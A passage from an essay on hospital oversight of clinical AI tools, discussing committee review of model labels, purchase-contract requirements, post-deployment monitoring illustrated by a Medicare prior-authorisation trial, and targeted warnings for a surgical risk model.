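Having a committee read the labels takes less time than having every clinician read them. If 300 clinicians each spent ten minutes on a label, they would use 50 hours. Six committee members could spend two hours each and use 12, with time to check the outcome definitions and ask the developers for results from comparable hospitals. The members would need some training, which a small hospital may have nobody to give. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when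 the British medicines regulator brought together clinicians, regulators and data scientists to compare AI models, the organisers first gave the group a short tutorial.

After the repeal, committees will also have to obtain the information themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small one has less bargaining power. Under a common rule, both get the same label without negotiating.

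A committee also needs to know how the tool performs after the hospital starts using it. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare trial in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. A description of the training data would not have shown this. It became known because Medicare kept records of the reviews and a lawsuit made them public.

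A committee can learn from the label that MySurgeryRisk is less reliable for transferred patients, but a surgeon needs to know this when seeing one of those patients. The model already uses the source of admission as an input variable, so the software could show a short warning for transferred patients only. Surgeons would then see the warning rarely enough that they might read it.
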